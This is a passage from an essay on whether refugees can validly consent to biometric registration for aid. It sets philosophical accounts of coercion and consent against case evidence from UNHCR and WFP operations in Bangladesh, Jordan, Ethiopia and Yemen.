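A defender could reply that consent need not be voluntary in Olsaretti's sense to be valid. She developed her definition for a debate about whether market outcomes are just because people chose them, and it may suit that debate without being a good test of valid consent in hospitals. On this view, the patient's consent can still be valid, but showing that a refugee's choice is involuntary is no longer enough to show that her consent is invalid.

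### What sets the surgeon apart

The surgeon, unlike the robber, did not cause the patient's predicament. This matters, since someone who poisons a woman and then sells her the antidote is no better than a robber. But people can also coerce those whose troubles they did not cause. Millum (2013), in *Consent Under Pressure*, mentions a would-be rescuer who refuses to pull a drowning man from the water unless the man signs over all his property. The rescuer didn't push him in, but if he has a duty to pull him out, he is threatening to withhold help that he owes. UNHCR did not drive the Rohingya out of Rakhine State, but that alone cannot show that its demands are acceptable.

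The surgeon's demand also serves the patient, because the operation treats her, whereas taking someone's fingerprints does not feed them. But organisations often set conditions that mainly serve other people, without wronging anyone. Hospitals make patients wear masks to protect staff, and Steel and Wendler note that drivers may have to fit a muffler even when it raises their costs and slows them down. Nor does a benefit make consent valid. If a surgeon forces a patient to agree at gunpoint, her consent is invalid even if the operation would leave her better off.

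A patient in a public hospital may well have a right to an operation, so it is doubtful that the surgeon may set conditions because he owes her nothing. He can't operate without cutting her. Now suppose he also refuses to operate unless she lets a company keep some of her tissue. She is just as desperate, but he could easily operate without that condition. If she has a right to the operation, her agreement about the tissue looks coerced, while her agreement to the surgery remains valid.

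The US Office for Human Research Protections rejected a similar demand in clinical trials that might benefit participants medically. It decided that these trials cannot require participants to let researchers keep leftover samples for unspecified future studies, because it considered such a requirement coercive. According to data that Steel and Wendler cite, between 4% and 40% of people would refuse this use of their samples.

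Steel and Wendler disagree with the regulators. They argue that nobody has a right to join a trial on whatever terms they like, and that researchers may set conditions that serve the legitimate aims of research, including its value to society. They think strict necessity is too demanding a standard, because researchers could make every scan and blood test optional and still answer their question eventually, but at enormous cost and with more people exposed to unsafe drugs. Their own standard would still rule out some conditions, such as requiring participants to wash the researchers' cars, even if the study protocol included it.

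This argument applies only partly to food aid. A trial participant usually has no prior right to an experimental drug, whereas a person confined to a camp has a strong claim to food. But that claim is only to a fair share, so if an agency has to check who has already collected a ration, submitting to a reasonable check may be part of claiming it. Whether the check needs to involve biometrics is an empirical question.

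### Why duress defeats consent

Dougherty (2019), in *Why does duress undermine consent?*, uses a pair of cases to argue that threats don't invalidate consent by weakening the victim's will. In the first, a customer tells the owner of a struggling nightclub that he will stop coming, which would cost the club $1,000 in profit, unless she lets him into the VIP area. In the second, he threatens to spread false rumours that would cost the club the same amount. She gives in both times. The pressure on her is the same, and she acts just as voluntarily, but only the threat of slander makes her consent invalid.

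Dougherty thinks the difference is that she has a legitimate complaint about the slander. Under his "Complaint Principle", consent is normally invalid if a person gives it only because someone has attached a penalty to refusing, and if she can legitimately complain about how that penalty changes her incentives. The complaint must be about her incentives because people can have other grievances about how someone asked. If the club owner's husband humiliates her by threatening the boycott, he wrongs her, but her consent is still valid.

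Pallikkathayil (2011), in *The Possibility of Choice*, proposes a closely related condition, that the person must have a "legitimate demand" that the other party not impose the penalty. On both philosophers' accounts, the cancer patient's consent is valid because she has no complaint against the surgeon for the fact that she will die of cancer if she refuses surgery.

Consent can be invalid even when the person imposing the penalty has no bad intentions. Dougherty imagines a man who knows he will lose control and smash a woman's glasses unless she lets him pinch her, and who warns her out of concern. Her consent would be just as invalid as if he had meant to threaten her. Similarly, if an agency has no right to deny food to families who refuse a scan, an official who explains the rule kindly and with regret does not make their consent valid.

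Millum explains the effect of threats in terms of control. A powerful threat lets the coercer make a decision that belongs to the victim. A robber who says only "Your money or I mock you!" does not have enough control to invalidate consent, because anyone could reasonably resist. Some threats are legitimate even though they control the decision. If a woman tells her boyfriend to pay rent or she will leave him, the money he pays is hers, even if he dreads the breakup.

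Millum and Dougherty disagree about whether weak threats invalidate consent. Suppose an agency wrongly sends people who refuse to share their data to the back of the queue, and someone agrees just to avoid waiting an extra half hour. On Millum's account, her consent is probably valid because she could have put up with the wait. On Dougherty's account, illegitimate pressure invalidates her consent if it is why she agreed, even if it was easy to resist.

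The pressure may also come from someone other than the organisation asking for consent. The camp leader whose account Fortify Rights published said that a Bangladeshi officer had hit him for not agreeing to the Smart Cards. If he had then given UNHCR his fingerprints, would his consent have been valid?

Franklin Miller and Wertheimer argue that consent can survive this kind of third-party coercion, because the person receiving the consent is not doing the coercing. Millum disagrees. He describes a woman who gives a stranger $500 because someone else has threatened to beat her up if she doesn't. When she escapes and asks for the money back, the stranger ought to return it, even though he took it innocently. Millum thinks this shows that her consent was invalid.

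But Millum also thinks it is sometimes right to act on invalid consent. Suppose the coercer will beat the woman unless she gets a tattoo, and the tattooist cannot stop him. She explains this and asks the tattooist to go ahead. The tattooist may do so, since that is what she most wants him to do given the threat. Millum's general test is whether acting on the consent would be a reasonable joint decision for both people, with each taking the other's position as seriously as their own. If the tattooist could easily protect her in another way that she would prefer, he should do that instead.

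Dougherty would say that the woman's consent to the tattoo is valid, because she sincerely authorises it given what the tattooist cannot change. Gerver (2021), in *Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, also allows that such consent can be valid, provided that the recipient of the consent offers every option it has a duty to offer and no autonomy-reducing option it has a duty not to offer. These philosophers disagree about whether to call the consent valid, but they would give UNHCR similar advice about the camp leader. If it knew about the beating and could protect him, or could give him a card without taking his fingerprints, it should do so. If it could do neither, it might be right to register him at his request.

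Donors can put an agency in a similar position. Suppose a donor will pay for food only if the agency collects fingerprints, and the agency cannot find the money elsewhere. A family might sincerely want the agency to accept those terms. But if the agency suggested the condition to the donor, or could get it removed by asking, the family could fairly reply that the agency should ask the donor to drop it.

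### Inducements and structural coercion

The *Belmont Report*, an influential set of US research guidelines, distinguishes coercion from undue influence. Coercion involves an intentional, overt threat of harm, while undue influence works through "an excessive, unwarranted, inappropriate or improper reward" (quoted in *Medication assisted treatment (MAT) in criminal justice settings as a double-edged sword*). An ordinary reward can also become an undue influence if the person is especially vulnerable.

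Even a modest incentive, such as a food ration, could be irresistible to someone who has nothing to eat. *Ethical standards for mental health and psychosocial support research in emergencies* reviews a dispute among research ethicists about whether incentives can be coercive. O'Mathuna suggests that they are more likely to be coercive in emergencies. Benatar argues that incentives cannot be coercion, and recognises that research may give people access to health care that they already have a right to but cannot get. The review also describes pressures unrelated to rewards, including fear of outsiders and a belief that refusing a visitor's request would be inhospitable.

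The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel thinks most worries about undue inducement are confused. He argued in 2004 and 2005 that an inducement is undue only if it is so attractive that it distorts people's judgement and leads them to take a serious and unreasonable risk. Ethics committees are supposed to reject studies with unreasonable risks, so if they do their job, no payment can tempt anyone into such a study.

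Emanuel seems right that the problem isn't usually bad judgement. A mother who gives her fingerprints to get rice for her children is probably making a sensible decision. But his argument relies on someone independent having checked the risks. UNHCR accepted that it had not carried out a full impact assessment before the data sharing in Bangladesh, so it could not use his argument to reassure refugees about the risks.

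Fisher (2013), in *Expanding the frame of voluntariness in informed consent*, argues that the concepts of coercion and undue influence are too narrow. She introduced the term "structural coercion" for the ways that social, economic and political conditions compel people to join clinical research, even when nobody at the clinic threatens them. Poor people in the United States, for example, may join a trial because it is one of the few ways they can get health care or earn money. Fisher wants ethicists to look at who takes part in research across many studies, as well as at what happens between each researcher and participant.

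People under this kind of pressure can still know exactly what they are doing. *The ‘empty choice’*, an article on medical research in sub-Saharan Africa, stresses that structural coercion does not imply a lack of autonomy or understanding. It quotes Fisher's observation that people may turn to research "in order to mitigate the threat of structural violence", meaning the harm that social arrangements do to them. Refugees may register for much the same reason, since a card can protect them from a danger that the agency issuing it did not create.

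Looking only for an individual coercer can miss serious wrongs. *The Insult of Involuntary Adoption and the Moral Seriousness of MOTHERHOOD* describes unmarried American women who, in the decades before *Roe v. Wade* (the 1973 Supreme Court ruling on abortion), gave up their babies under pressure from their families, social expectations and lack of money. It would be strange to conclude that they chose freely just because no single person had made an irresistible threat.

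But it would also go too far to say that unjust conditions always invalidate consent. Enoch warns that almost all real-world consent might then be invalid, because almost everyone makes agreements under conditions that are not perfectly just. A poor woman, for example, could not then validly accept a job or consent to dental treatment. Structural coercion is therefore more convincing as a criticism of the people who maintain unjust conditions than as a test of whether a particular person's consent is valid. Dougherty leaves structural constraints for another occasion, but suggests asking which parts of their social environment people have to accept when they consent, and which they can still legitimately complain about.

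### Fingerprints for food

Suppose a family depends on a camp for all its food, and an official tells them they will receive none unless they give their fingerprints. They would rather not, but they agree in order to eat. Whether their consent is valid depends on details the official did not mention.

In the "food owed" case, the agency owes the family a ration whether or not they give their fingerprints, and could deliver it without taking any. In the "fair shares" case, there isn't enough food for everyone, some families are collecting twice, and fingerprinting is the only workable way to stop them.

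In the other two cases, the family has already registered for food, and the official asks whether the agency may also share their fingerprints with a government ministry. The family can refuse and still receive their full ration. In the "known option" case, they understand this. In the "mistaken belief" case, they think they will lose their food if they refuse, so they agree.

The table covers only the effects of pressure. Consent might still be invalid for another reason, such as what the family was told. For Olsaretti, the table shows only whether the choice is voluntary, since her definition does not by itself settle whether consent is valid.

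| Case | Wertheimer | Olsaretti | Dougherty | Millum | Why the verdicts agree or differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food owed | Invalid | Involuntary | Invalid | Invalid | Hunger is unacceptable, and the agency has no right to make the family choose it |
| Fair shares | Valid | Involuntary | Valid | Valid | Olsaretti considers how bad refusing would be; the others consider whether the agency may impose that cost |
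| Known option | Valid | Voluntary | Valid | Valid | The family loses nothing by refusing and knows it |
| Mistaken belief | Valid | Involuntary, if beliefs count | Invalid | Probably valid | Dougherty considers what the family fears; Wertheimer and Millum consider what someone has threatened |

Nozick reaches the same verdict as Wertheimer in the "food owed" case, because the family would prefer the moral baseline. A good reason not to rely on prediction alone is that the verdict would then depend on what usually happened in the camp. A family that had received food without a scan last month would face a threat, while a new arrival might receive an offer, even if the agency owed them both the same ration.

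The "fair shares" case is harder than it looks in the table. The agency could give this one family a ration without a scan, and the family would prefer that. So the agency cannot defend the scan by saying that the family sincerely authorised it in circumstances the agency couldn't change. Its best defence is that the family has no legitimate complaint against a check that everyone must go through for the food to be shared fairly. That defence is much weaker if a less intrusive check would work equally well, or if staff exempt their friends.

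The family may also have a serious complaint against whoever caused the shortage, even if every official at the desk behaved perfectly. But a donor who cuts the food budget isn't attaching a penalty to refusing to give fingerprints, so on the Complaint Principle the complaint would not invalidate the family's consent to the scan.

*Coerced Consent with an Unknown Future* (Dougherty 2020) addresses the "mistaken belief" case. A man forced to dance at gunpoint is equally coerced whether or not the gun is loaded. Dougherty concludes that the validity of consent depends on the penalties people believe they face. Under the resulting "Subjective Principle", consent is invalid if a person gives it because she believes that refusing would bring a penalty, and if that penalty would be illegitimate.

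If an aid recipient agrees because she merely suspects that she might otherwise lose her ration, her consent is still invalid on this principle. This covers the Rohingya man who thought he would lose his Smart Card if he refused to let Myanmar have his data. If UNHCR is right that he would have received the card anyway, withholding it would have been illegitimate by the agency's own standards.

A penalty undermines consent only if it is in fact illegitimate. Dougherty gives the example of a coach who threatens to drop a player for refusing a steroid test. The player may sincerely think this is outrageous, but if the coach has the right to do it, the player's consent to the test is still valid. Likewise, a family's belief that a fair food check is unfair doesn't by itself invalidate their consent.

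Dougherty acknowledges that this principle is hard on organisations that act in good faith. An official might explain the choice clearly, have no idea that the family has misunderstood, and still fail to get valid consent. Someone who accepts Wertheimer's account could object that the family did not understand what they were agreeing to, rather than that the official coerced them. On either explanation, an agency that wants valid consent has to make sure people know they can refuse, even if its rules already allow them to.

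### Invalid consent and wrongful demands

People who object to compulsory fingerprinting often argue both that refugees' consent is invalid and that the agency should not have demanded fingerprints, but either claim can be true without the other.

The family who wanted a card to show the police would give their fingerprints without being threatened. If the agency wrongly tells them that they won't get food without fingerprints, that threat isn't why they agree. On Dougherty's principle their consent could be valid, but the agency still wrongs them by threatening to withhold food that it owes them. It should stop making the threat even if every family in the camp would have agreed without it.

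In the "mistaken belief" case, by contrast, consent may be invalid even though the official did nothing wrong. Millum similarly argues that in cases of third-party coercion, someone who innocently relies on invalid consent is not to blame. But the stranger should return the $500 once he finds out, and an agency that discovers a widespread misunderstanding cannot go on relying on the answers it collected.

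An agency might instead argue that it may take fingerprints without valid consent, on another ground such as preventing fraud that would leave other families hungry. It would then have to defend that ground, and couldn't cite the family's agreement as proof that it was entitled to their data.

Valid consent does not rule out the wrong of exploitation, which is taking unfair advantage of someone. Suppose a company that owes the refugees nothing visits the camp and offers each adult a small bag of rice for an iris scan that it will use to test its software. It explains the risks honestly. Everyone already has enough to survive, and anyone can refuse without losing their usual ration. But people are hungry enough to accept far less than the company would have to pay anyone else.

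On Wertheimer's and Dougherty's accounts, these refugees could validly consent. In his work on exploitation, Wertheimer accepts that two sides can agree to a deal, and both benefit from it, while one exploits the other. The company wrongs the refugees through the terms of the deal, because it uses their poverty to get their data at an unfair price or to make them carry risks that it should carry.

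If the company may stay away from the camp entirely, how can it be wrong to visit and leave people slightly better off? One answer is that being free to refuse a deal does not make all terms acceptable. Millum thinks that someone who may be permitted to walk away from a person under threat still may not use her predicament to get something he has no right to.

The puzzle affects how to respond to exploitation. Banning the company from the camp would protect people's data but also take away the extra rice, and some people might reasonably object. Requiring the company to pay a fair price and accept liability for any harm would often be better.

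### Respecting dependent people's choices

If officials conclude too quickly that dependent people cannot consent, they may see little reason to ask them. They would then decide on a refugee's behalf whether a card is worth her fingerprints, although she will have to live with the result.

People still act as agents even when they are coerced. Enoch observes that a man who pays a thug to avoid a beating may later be proud of responding in the safest way for himself and others. His pride would make no sense if he had not acted as an agent. Enoch uses this example to reject Millum's claim that the problem with threats is that the coercer takes control of the victim's decision.

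Enoch proposes that people always consent to one thing rather than another. On this view, the family in the "food owed" case agreed to give fingerprints rather than go hungry. That was a sensible decision and deserves respect. They did not agree to give fingerprints rather than receive food without a scan, because nobody gave them that option. The agency can respect the family's decision and still have no right to limit them to a choice between giving fingerprints and going hungry.

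Zara Rahman's view that real consent is "practically impossible" between such unequal parties is therefore too sweeping. It fits the "food owed" case well, but a family may know they can safely refuse a request even from a far more powerful agency. If they agree, treating their consent as invalid would mean ignoring them on one of the few matters where they had a real choice.

An organisation that controls people's options will find it convenient to praise their ability to choose for themselves. But the argument for respecting their choices also applies to refusals, which have to meet fewer conditions than consent to be effective. Valid consent gives an organisation a permission it did not have before, so it matters how the organisation got it. A refusal gives no new permission, so even a frightened or badly informed refugee who says no has not given the aid agency permission to take her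 fingerprints.

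## What registrants are told and what happens when they refuse

UNHCR's official policy in Jordan allows refugees to register without giving biometrics. In early 2021, researchers interviewed 45 refugees there whose irises had been scanned, and none knew about this option. People rely largely on what staff tell them to judge whether they can refuse, so poor information can make their consent less voluntary as well as less informed.

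### Iris scans in Jordan

*Digital identity, biometrics and inclusion in humanitarian responses to refugee crises* (Holloway, Al Masri and Abu Yahia, 2021) draws on interviews with 45 refugees in Jordan, 40 of them Syrian. The researchers conducted the interviews for ODI, a research institute in London. All 45 refugees lived outside the camps and had collected cash aid by looking into an iris scanner at a bank machine. The researchers found most of them through a Facebook group and spoke to them by phone, so the sample was not representative. But they had chosen Jordan partly because it had used biometrics for years without major documented problems. They avoided the Rohingya camps because questions about biometrics might have caused fear there. If refugees knew little about the scans even in Jordan, people in tenser places may well know less.

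None of the 45 said that staff had explained the iris scan at registration, beyond calling it standard procedure. Most said, "they didn't tell us, and we didn't ask". One person asked why staff were scanning irises, and the staff replied, "we don't have information".

Most interviewees guessed for themselves that the scan's purpose was to make sure aid reached the right person, which is correct but incomplete. They were less accurate about who could see their data. Most thought that Cairo Amman Bank, which pays out the cash, had access to it, but someone familiar with the system told the researchers that the bank has no direct access. Others assumed that donor countries had their data, because the text message announcing a payment names the donor.

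Nobody mentioned the Syrian government, and the reported answers do not include Jordan's government either. Yet an informant in Jordan told the researchers that Jordan's government has full access to UNHCR's data and compares it with its own counter-terrorism records. UNHCR says it shares only basic details, such as names, and no biometrics.

People were reluctant to ask questions because they needed the aid. One refugee said, "I am in need of every penny, so I didn't ask". Others thought refusing would make them look suspicious. Some would not even report a faulty scanner because they feared UNHCR would cut off their payments.

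This makes it hard to interpret surveys by the agencies that pay the aid. A 2016 UNHCR study found that 95.5% of recipients were satisfied with how they received their cash. In the ODI interviews, 29 people preferred a bank card and 10 preferred the iris scan. The other six gave no preference because they felt they had no choice. A recipient could be satisfied because the money arrived and still prefer a card, which a relative can use when the recipient is ill.

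UNHCR gives a more favourable account. In 2022 its spokesperson Roland Schoenbauer said staff explained why they wanted the data when asking refugees for permission, and that anyone who opted out would receive the same level of assistance. He was speaking in Azraq, a camp of nearly 40,000 Syrians who pay for groceries with an iris scan. Context's *In Jordan, refugees scan irises to collect aid. But is it ethical?* also quotes Mohammad Jabbar al-Helak, a refugee who trusted UNHCR with his data and found the scan much better than a card he could lose.

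The digital rights group Access Now had objected a year earlier, "When you have no choice, you can't consent". Its *Iris scanning of refugees is disproportionate and dangerous* (2021) criticised making the scans a condition for buying food or getting cash. But if Schoenbauer is right, people in Azraq do have a choice. The ODI interviews suggest that refugees elsewhere in Jordan had not heard of one, and UNHCR could fix that fairly cheaply by telling them.

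### Refugees in Ethiopia

UNHCR introduced its biometric system in Ethiopia in 2017. Tekle, a journalist based there, interviewed several refugees by phone for Global Voices. Some were Eritreans in Hitsats camp, in the northern region of Tigray, and others were South Sudanese in Jewi camp, in the west. They said that staff had briefed them on the registration but never mentioned any risks. One said that "being asked for consent is seen as a luxury right."

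Former Eritrean soldiers in Hitsats were afraid that Ethiopia would pass their data to the government they had fled. The two countries fought a war from 1998 to 2000 but restored diplomatic ties in July 2018, which made cooperation seem more likely. An explanation that left out this risk would have done little to help a deserter decide whether to register.

UNHCR's spokesperson in Ethiopia, Kisut Gebregzabiher, denied that the agency shared refugees' data with any outside party. He said staff had explained the "benefits and implications" of the system before they began. When Global Voices asked what he meant by implications, he answered, "the disadvantages of not implementing the digital system." By his account, staff described the benefits of the system and the drawbacks of not having it, which supports the refugees' complaint more than it rebuts it.

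Gebregzabiher and the refugees also disagreed about refusals. The refugees had heard that anyone who refused would lose food rations and all other UNHCR aid. They said several people who refused had left the camps, and some had gone back to South Sudan. Members of some Christian groups in Jewi had refused on religious grounds. Gebregzabiher had not seen anyone refuse, and he credited an awareness campaign for the lack of resistance. But if refusing means losing food, people may register without understanding or wanting the system. Officials can also easily overlook people who refuse and leave.

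Research by The Engine Room, cited by Holloway and colleagues, found similar problems. In Ethiopia, only one in 25 refugees had heard how UNHCR would use their data, and only one in 16 said anyone had asked for their consent. These look like counts from a small group of interviewees rather than national estimates. In Bangladesh, several Rohingya thought the iris scanner was checking for eye disease, and some suggested that the people doing the scanning had encouraged this belief. Someone who thinks the scan is an eye test has not consented to its use to identify her.

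The UN's internal auditors reached a similar conclusion without relying on a few refugees' memories. In 2016 they reviewed UNHCR's biometric system in five countries and found that staff in four of them gave people less information than UNHCR's data protection policy required. They saw no evidence that staff had told people their rights and obligations, for example through leaflets. UNHCR accepted the recommendations and promised to include data protection in its training.

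### What the interviews leave uncertain

None of these studies tested comprehension. The interviewers mostly asked people what staff had told them, sometimes long after they had registered. People may forget the explanation but understand the system well from using it every month, or remember a long explanation that they mostly misunderstood. The ODI question about who had access to the data came closest to a test, because the researchers could compare some of the answers with the facts.

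A better test would be for an independent interviewer to ask people, soon after they register, who will receive their data, whether they can refuse, and what they would lose by refusing. Researchers could then compare the answers with the actual rules to find out whether people wrongly fear a penalty or wrongly believe they can refuse safely. Refugees in two Bangladeshi camps say that staff led them to make the second mistake.

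### The families who refused in Bangladesh

The Nayapara and Kutupalong registered camps house Rohingya who arrived in the early 1990s and their families. On 2 May 2023, UNHCR and the government began updating the refugees' records. Everyone aged five and over had to give biometrics.

UNHCR and the government made attendance compulsory, warning in the *Registration Update Exercise Notice* that people who "fail to show up" would be "inactivated" in the database and receive no future assistance. The notice did not explain what would happen to someone who came but declined the biometric scan, or who would receive the data.

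The update went slowly. By the end of October 2023, staff had verified 21% of the 23,282 "households" they planned to reach in Nayapara, according to UNHCR's *Operational Update* (2023). The 23,282 probably refers to people, since that many households would contain more than 100,000 people.

In 2025 The Diplomat reported that 300 to 400 families had lost their food and cooking fuel because they refused to give biometrics. In a letter dated 17 March, UNHCR's head of operations in Cox's Bazar, Yoko Akasaka, confirmed that people without biometric registration could receive no humanitarian assistance, and urged the families to enrol "as soon as possible".

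The families who refused biometrics lost their whole ration, which was then worth $12 per person a month, or $60 for a family of five. Bangladesh also bars refugees from working. In 2023, when a lack of donations forced WFP to cut the ration to $8, it found that 90% of camp residents could not afford an adequate diet, according to Michigan Public's *Food assistance slashed for hundreds of thousands of Rohingya refugees*.

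It isn't clear how many people this affected. *Biometric Aid Cutoff*, by the Rohingya news outlet Rohingya Khobor, counts about 400 people instead of 400 families, and contrasts them with the more than 1.13 million who "complied". That comparison is misleading because most of the 1.13 million had registered in earlier exercises and staff had not asked them to take part in this one. The Diplomat's opinion article estimates that at least 2,000 people lost aid. Even if all 2,000 lived in Nayapara, they would be less than a tenth of the people due for verification there.

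### Why they refused

The Diplomat's opinion article "No Fingerprint, No Food" gives the fullest account of the families' reasons. Its author openly campaigns for the families and relies on long conversations with a few of them. The outlet's news report is more restrained, but the two refugees it quotes, Abu Taleb and Mohammed Iqbal, also appear in the opinion article, so the two pieces are not independent evidence of how officials behaved.

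Many of the families wanted to keep the documents UNHCR had issued in 1991 and 1992. They said officers had told them the new registration would replace these documents, and they were afraid of losing the legal status that came with the papers. UNHCR had announced that it would reissue documents. Refusing did not protect the old papers, because UNHCR says people who do not complete verification cannot receive valid documentation.

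The families also worried about who would get their data. No one interviewed had a written guarantee that their fingerprints would not go to Myanmar or to Bangladeshi agencies. According to the opinion article, officials asked some people to sign slips authorising such sharing after they protested. The families had seen Bangladesh send other Rohingya people's details to Myanmar, so their concern was reasonable.

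Some refugees also objected that the new cards omit the word "Rohingya", which older ration books included. They feared that losing the name would weaken their claim to citizenship if they ever returned to Myanmar. One elder compared it to "having a father but being forbidden to call him father". UNHCR confirmed in the March letter that the cards would not show ethnicity. Privacy safeguards could not have resolved this objection, because it was about what the authorities were willing to print on the card.

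Some families also said officials had misled them about whether they could refuse. Afzol Mia, who has lived in Nayapara since 1991, said, "They said it was optional, then they took away our food." According to the public notice, attendance was required. Yet under UNHCR's worldwide guidance, staff are supposed to remind people that registration is voluntary, so an officer following it could have given the assurance Mia remembers.

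Nur Hossain said that at a meeting in the Camp-in-Charge's office, a UNHCR officer told him and about 50 other people, "Do the biometrics, or you will face consequences later". A refugee who spoke anonymously to Rohingya Khobor remembered a similar warning and said that nobody had explained what the consequences would be. If staff already knew that people who refused would lose their food, they should have said so plainly, because a vague warning pressures people without giving them the information they need to decide.

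### UNHCR's defence

UNHCR gave its fullest public reply to Biometric Update, a trade publication. In *UNHCR biometric verification standoff leaves 400 refugee families off food aid list*, a representative says that refugees received clear information and individual counselling, and that they can object to the processing of their data on "legitimate grounds relating to their situation". Staff review each objection for specific protection risks, meaning dangers that registration might create for that person. In its review, UNHCR found no grounds for treating these refugees differently from others in the camps.

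This kind of review might help a woman whose violent husband could trace her through a registration record, but it is much less suited to objections that a whole community shares. If everyone has reason to fear that Bangladesh will pass their data to Myanmar, no individual faces a special risk, so nobody qualifies for an exception. UNHCR would need to assess whether the shared fear is justified, as well as whether one family has more to fear than its neighbours.

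UNHCR also said it does not share Rohingya refugees' biometric data with Myanmar. This does not fully address the families' concern, because Bangladesh sent data from the earlier joint registration, including thumbprint images, to Myanmar.

UNHCR said it withheld food because funding was shrinking and it had to prevent aid from being diverted. It told The Diplomat that biometrics help prevent fraud, distribute aid efficiently and keep donors' confidence. These are serious concerns, but UNHCR did not explain in either reply why it couldn't check these few hundred families in another way. A protection officer reportedly told Hossain, "We cannot assist refugees in two different systems". Running two systems would be inconvenient, but that is not a good enough reason to deny a family food.

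Several refugee law experts told The Diplomat that making rations and health care depend on biometrics appeared inconsistent with UNHCR's own standards. The advocacy group Privacy International went further, saying that a decision not to register should never lead to denial of services. That rule could also protect someone who avoids registration to collect aid twice. An agency could accept the principle and still require other proof that a family has not already collected its share.

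### Clinics, rations and the complaint to the UN

Both sides agree that the families lost food, but they disagree about health care. UNHCR says that refugees who refused could still use health facilities, education, shelter, civil registration support and some protection services. It also told The Diplomat that it had identified "no specific protection risks" from suspending the distributions.

Iqbal said clinics had turned away people who showed their old documents, and Mia said his family had no access to clinics. But Rohingya Khobor, although sympathetic to people who had refused, reported in June 2025 that they still had access to health care.

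Both accounts could be partly true. UNHCR may have kept clinics open to everyone while a guard or receptionist asked for a valid card, which these families did not have. Akasaka's letter may have added to the confusion by ruling out humanitarian assistance in general. UNHCR provided more than 505,000 primary health consultations in 2025, according to its *Annual Results Report 2025 Bangladesh* (2026). If clinics recorded registration numbers, UNHCR could help settle the question by checking whether people with inactive records received treatment after March 2025. The clinic records would not show how many people had been turned away, so someone would also need to ask the families.

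To get their rations back, the families held a sit-in outside the Camp-in-Charge's office in Nayapara on 3 March 2025 and sent registered letters to UNHCR and two Bangladeshi officials on 27 April. They then complained to four UN Special Rapporteurs, independent experts whose subjects include the rights to food and privacy, and asked for the immediate return of their aid and an independent review.

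No public report shows that UNHCR restored the rations without requiring biometrics, or that the Rapporteurs acted on the complaint. Some families may have regained their rations by agreeing to biometrics, since UNHCR said they could complete the process at any time. UNHCR processed status changes for 13,248 people in Bangladesh in 2025, but that total combines activations with inactivations and does not show what happened to these families.

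### The warning about deregistration

UNHCR has since issued a broader warning to Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. Its notices about the government database due in 2026 say that "refusing the processing of personal data may lead to deregistration". People could then lose protection and assistance "depending on the circumstances", which UNHCR does not specify.

This is consistent with UNHCR's 2021 claim that refugees could refuse to share their data with Myanmar and still receive the same services, because the two statements concern different permissions. A person can forbid one use of her record and remain registered, but if she forbids UNHCR to process her data at all, it cannot keep the record that registration consists of. Similarly, a hospital can easily treat a patient who won't let researchers see her notes, but it would struggle to treat one who won't let it keep any.

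| What the person refuses | Where | What UNHCR said would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Paying by iris scan | Azraq camp, Jordan | Same level of assistance |
| Sharing data with Myanmar | Bangladesh, registration from 2018 | Registration and the same services |
| Giving biometrics in the records update | Nayapara and Kutupalong registered camps | No valid documents or food distributions; other services continue |
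| Processing of personal data | Bangladesh, notices for the 2026 database | Possible deregistration and loss of protection and aid |

Refugees may find it hard to distinguish these permissions. Someone who has seen her neighbours lose their rations for refusing a scan could reasonably doubt that she can safely refuse to share data with Myanmar. Staff would need to tell her explicitly that the rules are different, and she would need to believe them.

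The new notices also leave unclear what happens if a woman is happy for UNHCR to hold her record but does not want the Election Commission to see it. Refugees have already raised this objection in Rohingya Khobor's *Rohingya Reject UNHCR Bangladesh Biometric Data Agreement, Fear Persecution*. They describe access for Bangladeshi agencies as a betrayal because UNHCR collected their biometrics for humanitarian purposes. An election official answers that the aim is to stop non-citizens from obtaining passports and other benefits meant for citizens.

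UNHCR tells refugees that they do not need to take any extra steps for the new arrangement to cover their data. The woman can object for reasons specific to her situation, but UNHCR warns that objecting, too, may in some circumstances lead to deregistration. It says the joint system requires "some personal data" but does not list which data or recipients are essential. She cannot tell whether objecting to one recipient would put her food at risk, so she may decide it is safer to say nothing. UNHCR could solve much of this problem by publishing a list of the uses people can refuse without penalty.

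The notices improve on the English receipts of 2018 in some ways. UNHCR publishes the privacy notice in English, Burmese and Rohingya, which partly addresses the families' complaint that they never received consent forms in Bangla or Rohingya. The notice also states clearly that UNHCR and Bangladesh will share a person's details with Myanmar only if UNHCR considers conditions suitable for return and the person has made an informed decision to go back.

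But neither the privacy notice nor the accompanying Q&A mentions the lists Myanmar has already received. A refugee who relied on them could easily conclude that no data had gone to Myanmar.

### Bargaining over biometrics in Yemen

Authorities can refuse biometrics too, and they have far more bargaining power than a family in a camp. In 2019 WFP wanted to register aid recipients biometrically in the parts of Yemen controlled by the Houthi movement, after finding that food was going to people not entitled to it. The Houthi authorities objected to WFP controlling the data, citing sovereignty and security. In June WFP suspended part of its food aid in Sana'a, the capital, which affected about 850,000 people. It kept feeding malnourished children and pregnant and nursing women.

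The two sides reached an agreement in August, and WFP resumed distributions. The authorities could negotiate over who would hold the data and how registration would work because WFP could not operate in their territory without them. A family that objects at a registration desk has no similar bargaining power, because the agency can carry on feeding everyone else if the family walks away.

But the authorities' refusal did not protect the people whose fingerprints were in dispute. Hundreds of thousands of them went without food because of an objection they may not have shared. The August agreement could not count as their consent either, because the authorities were negotiating partly for their own control over the data. Nobody in the talks represented a person in Sana'a who wanted neither WFP nor the Houthis to have her fingerprints.

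Refugees could bargain more effectively if they acted together. The Rohingya strike in November 2018 led the government and UNHCR to agree to talks, whereas the few hundred families in the registered camps held a sit-in and sent letters without securing any. But refugees in Bangladesh cannot elect leaders or establish formal structures, as UNHCR acknowledges, and their organisations cannot gain legal recognition. They therefore mostly have to object one at a time, even though the government can negotiate with UNHCR over access to the database that holds their information.

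## Later uses of the data and the limits of withdrawal

A refugee who regrets registering can tell UNHCR that she withdraws her consent. By then, other organisations may be using her data for purposes nobody mentioned when she gave it, and her withdrawal may not stop them.

Withdrawing consent has limited effect partly because agencies share copies of the data. When an agency sends a ministry a list of names, the ministry has its own copy, which does not change if a refugee later withdraws consent with the agency. If UNHCR erased every Rohingya refugee's record, Myanmar would still have the lists that Bangladesh sent it.

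A government can also use a record without copying it if an application programming interface (API) lets its computers query the database that holds the record. A passport office might send an applicant's fingerprints to UNHCR's system and learn that they belong to a registered refugee. UNHCR could then truthfully tell the refugee that her record had never left its servers, even though a passport officer had acted on it.

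Matching records in this way creates information that neither database contained. Suppose one database shows that a girl collected food in a refugee camp in 2006, and another shows a woman applying for a national identity card in 2022. If the fingerprints match, an official may conclude that the applicant is a foreigner. Nobody asked the girl's parents whether officials could draw that conclusion, and it may be false. A match shows that the two records belong to the same person, but not which record is right about her nationality.

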